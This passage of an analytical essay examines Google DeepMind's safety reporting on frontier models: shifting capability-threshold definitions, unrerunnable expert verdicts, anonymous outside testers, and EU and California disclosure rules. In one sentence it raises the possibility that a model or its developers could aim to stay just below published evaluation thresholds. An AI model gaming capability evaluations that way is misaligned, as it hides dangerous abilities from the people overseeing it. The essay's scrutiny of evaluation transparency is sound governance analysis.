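A company can switch to a harder test and still let readers compare new models with earlier ones, as long as it runs one model on both tests. Suppose Model A scores 30% on the old test and Model B scores 90%, and then Model C scores 60% on the new one. Readers can't tell from these scores whether C is better than B. If the company also runs B on the new test and it scores 5%, they can see that the improvements from A to B and from B to C were both large.

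When Google DeepMind tested Deep Think's cybersecurity capabilities, it also ran older models on the revised key skills challenges. It separately reported that the generation before Argon had completed five of the simulated attacks. It has not done the same for biological weapons, where the comparison between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro matters at least as much.

Cost may explain the difference, since a hacking challenge can run overnight on a spare computer, while repeating the weapons assessment would mean paying specialists to question an old model for days. That is a fair reason not to retest every old model, but Deep Think was the obvious one to retest because only it had set off a CBRN alert.

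### Definitions that moved

Google DeepMind published CCL verdicts for six of the models in the table, using three versions of its framework. It assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think under version 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro under version 3.0, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon under version 3.1. It published no verdicts under version 1.0.

The wording of a level can matter a lot. For the cyber level, Version 3.0 replaced the requirement of a tenfold cut in an attack's cost with a requirement of additional expected harm at severe scale.

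A hypothetical model cuts the cost of an attack from $400,000 to $100,000. This fourfold reduction falls well short of the old level. But if five criminal groups can afford the attack at the higher price and 30 can at the lower one, more attacks become possible. If each group tries once, with a 10% chance of causing $200 million in damage, the expected damage rises from $100 million to $600 million. A company could reasonably call the extra $500 million severe and decide that the model had reached the new level.

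Conversely, a model could reach the old level without adding much expected harm if it made an attack ten times cheaper but no additional group wanted to carry it out and existing groups attacked no more often.

Google DeepMind has good arguments for the new wording. The framework is meant to prevent harm, and a cost ratio is only a rough indication of harm. Google DeepMind (2025) also said that version 3.0 drew on "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", and a company would expect to learn something about defining thresholds from more than a year of testing. Other companies also have to define thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies, and METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the original 2024 edition.

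The company has not explained whether any verdict depends on the change. It could test this by judging one model under both the old and new definitions whenever it revises them. The company has also publicized its revisions less. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* noted that this version was the only one to appear without a press release.

### Verdicts that readers cannot rerun

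Google DeepMind has never based a CCL verdict on test scores alone. Its Gemini 3 Pro report described the CBRN verdict as a "holistic, expert-led decision". Readers can't reproduce how the company got from the scores to the verdict.

Some reliance on expert judgment that the public can't fully check is unavoidable. A formula that turned quiz scores into a verdict would be easy to check but probably wrong. An expert who knows that a certain step defeats most amateurs should give extra weight to a model's help with that step, and should not disclose publicly which step it is.

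Google DeepMind could publish the spread of the experts' estimates without revealing anything about the attack scenarios, so the need to keep those scenarios secret doesn't explain why it withholds this information. The spread would show readers whether the verdict was close. For example, if 15 experts all estimate that a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by three, the average is three. If 13 estimate two and the other two estimate ten, the average is still about three, but two experts think the danger is much greater than the others do.

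Google DeepMind could also publish its alert thresholds. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared what companies publish about dangerous capability tests. It listed "rule-in/out thresholds" among the details in Anthropic's biological weapons results. These are scores at which a company decides that a model does or does not have an ability. One drawback of publishing thresholds is that a model or its developers might aim to stay just below them. But secrecy does little to prevent this, because Google's developers already know the company's thresholds.

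Argon's report improves on this for one risk, losing control of the model, by including about three pages on the key assumptions behind Google DeepMind's assessment. Readers still can't rerun the assessment, but they can dispute its assumptions, and later events may show that one was wrong.

### Outside testers in summary

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called the outside groups "third party evaluator(s)", so readers could not tell who they were or how many there were in each domain.

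Google DeepMind said the outside results were consistent with its own in most domains and "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. This agreement is much less persuasive than it would be if the testers had published separately, because the company chose them, summarised their findings and decided whether those findings agreed with its own. The testers also worked on an earlier version of the model, though the company said the final version was not materially more capable. The company's own CBRN staff likewise ran their full tests on an earlier version and only limited tests on the final one.

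Testers' names can reasonably be kept private. A group known to hold attack scenarios could become a target for spies or criminals, and a government body may want to decide for itself when to reveal what it has tested. A short summary also keeps dangerous details out of public view.

Anthropic's practice suggests that these reasons don't apply to every tester. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the July edition of the same comparison, recorded that the consulting firm Deloitte red-teamed Claude 4 Opus for biological risks. The November edition credited other tests to SecureBio and Faculty, a British AI company.

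The commenter on thezvi explained that if outsiders know who tested a model, those testers can confirm the basic facts in the company's account, and readers can draw conclusions if the testers stay silent. An anonymous tester who thinks a summary is misleading has no easy way to say so, particularly if a contract forbids it. The same contract can bind a named group, so testers would also need the right to publish their own statement.

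Outside testing took up little space even in the much longer Argon report. Google DeepMind devoted roughly a page to outside testing in each of three areas, CBRN, hacking and manipulation, and about five pages to its own assessment of the CBRN critical level.

### How outsiders rate Google's reporting

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated Google's reporting on its chemical and biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as having a "moderate level of detail". It noted that Google gave numerical results, comparisons with other AI models and to some extent with people, and a verdict under its own framework. The institute rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus higher, with a "high level of detail" and more than ten evaluations, and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek's R1.

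The institute is not a neutral observer, but anyone can check most of what it recorded against the companies' documents. The rating is also out of date, because it came before the Deep Think card, with its account of the 15 experts, and before any of the FSF reports.

The institute's November edition recorded that Anthropic had run its final safety tests on the model version it released. That is better than testing a "similar earlier version", because further training can change a model in ways that a general benchmark does not detect.

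Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a broader index of company transparency in December 2025. It awards points for disclosing particular facts about a model, including many unrelated to dangerous capabilities. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google did not earn the points for disclosing how it pays for licensed training data or for naming its main sources of new data written by people. Google said it withheld the information about those sources "for safety and security reasons".

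Keeping data sources secret may have some security value, since someone who knew the sources could try to plant harmful material in them. But the security argument is much weaker here than for weapons scenarios, and Google also has commercial reasons not to tell competitors where it gets its data. "Security" can therefore refer to very different kinds of secrecy, and outsiders usually can't tell which kind they are seeing.

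A GovAI researcher's 2026 review of the framework is more recent, but it assesses the company's rules rather than its reports on particular models. No comparable outside rating covers the Argon report, by far Google's longest safety document on a single model.

### What the law now requires

When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, the dispute was about voluntary pledges with no deadlines. Two sets of legal rules have since changed that.

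The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, the day after Google released Deep Think. Companies with the most powerful models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. For models that were already on the market, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Act itself requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but not the results of dangerous capability tests.

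A voluntary Code of Practice, which Google has signed, fills in the details. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. METR (2025) published an example company framework based on the code's safety chapter, with separate sections on the contents of model reports, updates to them and independent outside assessors.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

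| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report on a new model | The AI Office gets the full report; the public gets a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce severe risks | The public |
| Deadline | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report; none for the public summary | Before release or at the same time |
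| What it covers | The risk assessment, the reasons for going ahead and any available reports from outside evaluators | Summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved |
| What the company may leave out of the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
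| Changes to the company's framework | The AI Office gets the updated version | The company publishes material changes within 30 days and explains them |

The European rules seem to have influenced Google's documents. Google DeepMind published its first FSF report three months after the Act began to apply to such models, and used the Act's term "systemic risk" in it. The title of Argon's "Safety & Security Report" nearly matches the code's name for the document companies must send to the AI Office. Nothing published under the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 was as detailed.

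California's deadline is the more important change for the public. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to fall under it, Google would have had to publish a summary of its results on the day of release. Labeling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and that description is hard to apply to a product open to hundreds of millions of free users.

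Neither set of rules would end the four problems described above. A company can meet California's requirements with a summary that contains a new test, a revised definition, an expert verdict without a threshold and a mention of unnamed evaluators. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to explain their redactions as far as the protected information allows, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for Google. The European AI Office can see much more than the public and can seek far larger fines, but the officials who scrutinize safety reports most closely may not be able to discuss them.

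The deadline also raises questions about both recent releases. Google gave Argon to cyber defenders around 30 September so that they could look for flaws in software, which doesn't sound like evaluating the model. If it wasn't, Google needed to publish a summary by then. The index dates Argon's card 13 October, but that doesn't show whether an earlier version existed. Google could reply that the defenders were also testing the model.

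No such argument applies to Carbon after 10 November, when it became available to everyone. Google calls Carbon its strongest model, so it is very likely above the computing threshold. If it is, the summary was due by that day. SB 53 doesn't require Google to call the summary a model card or list it in the index, so the missing entry on 23 November doesn't prove a violation. But a reader who checked the index, as Google recommends, would have found no safety results for Carbon almost two weeks after its release.
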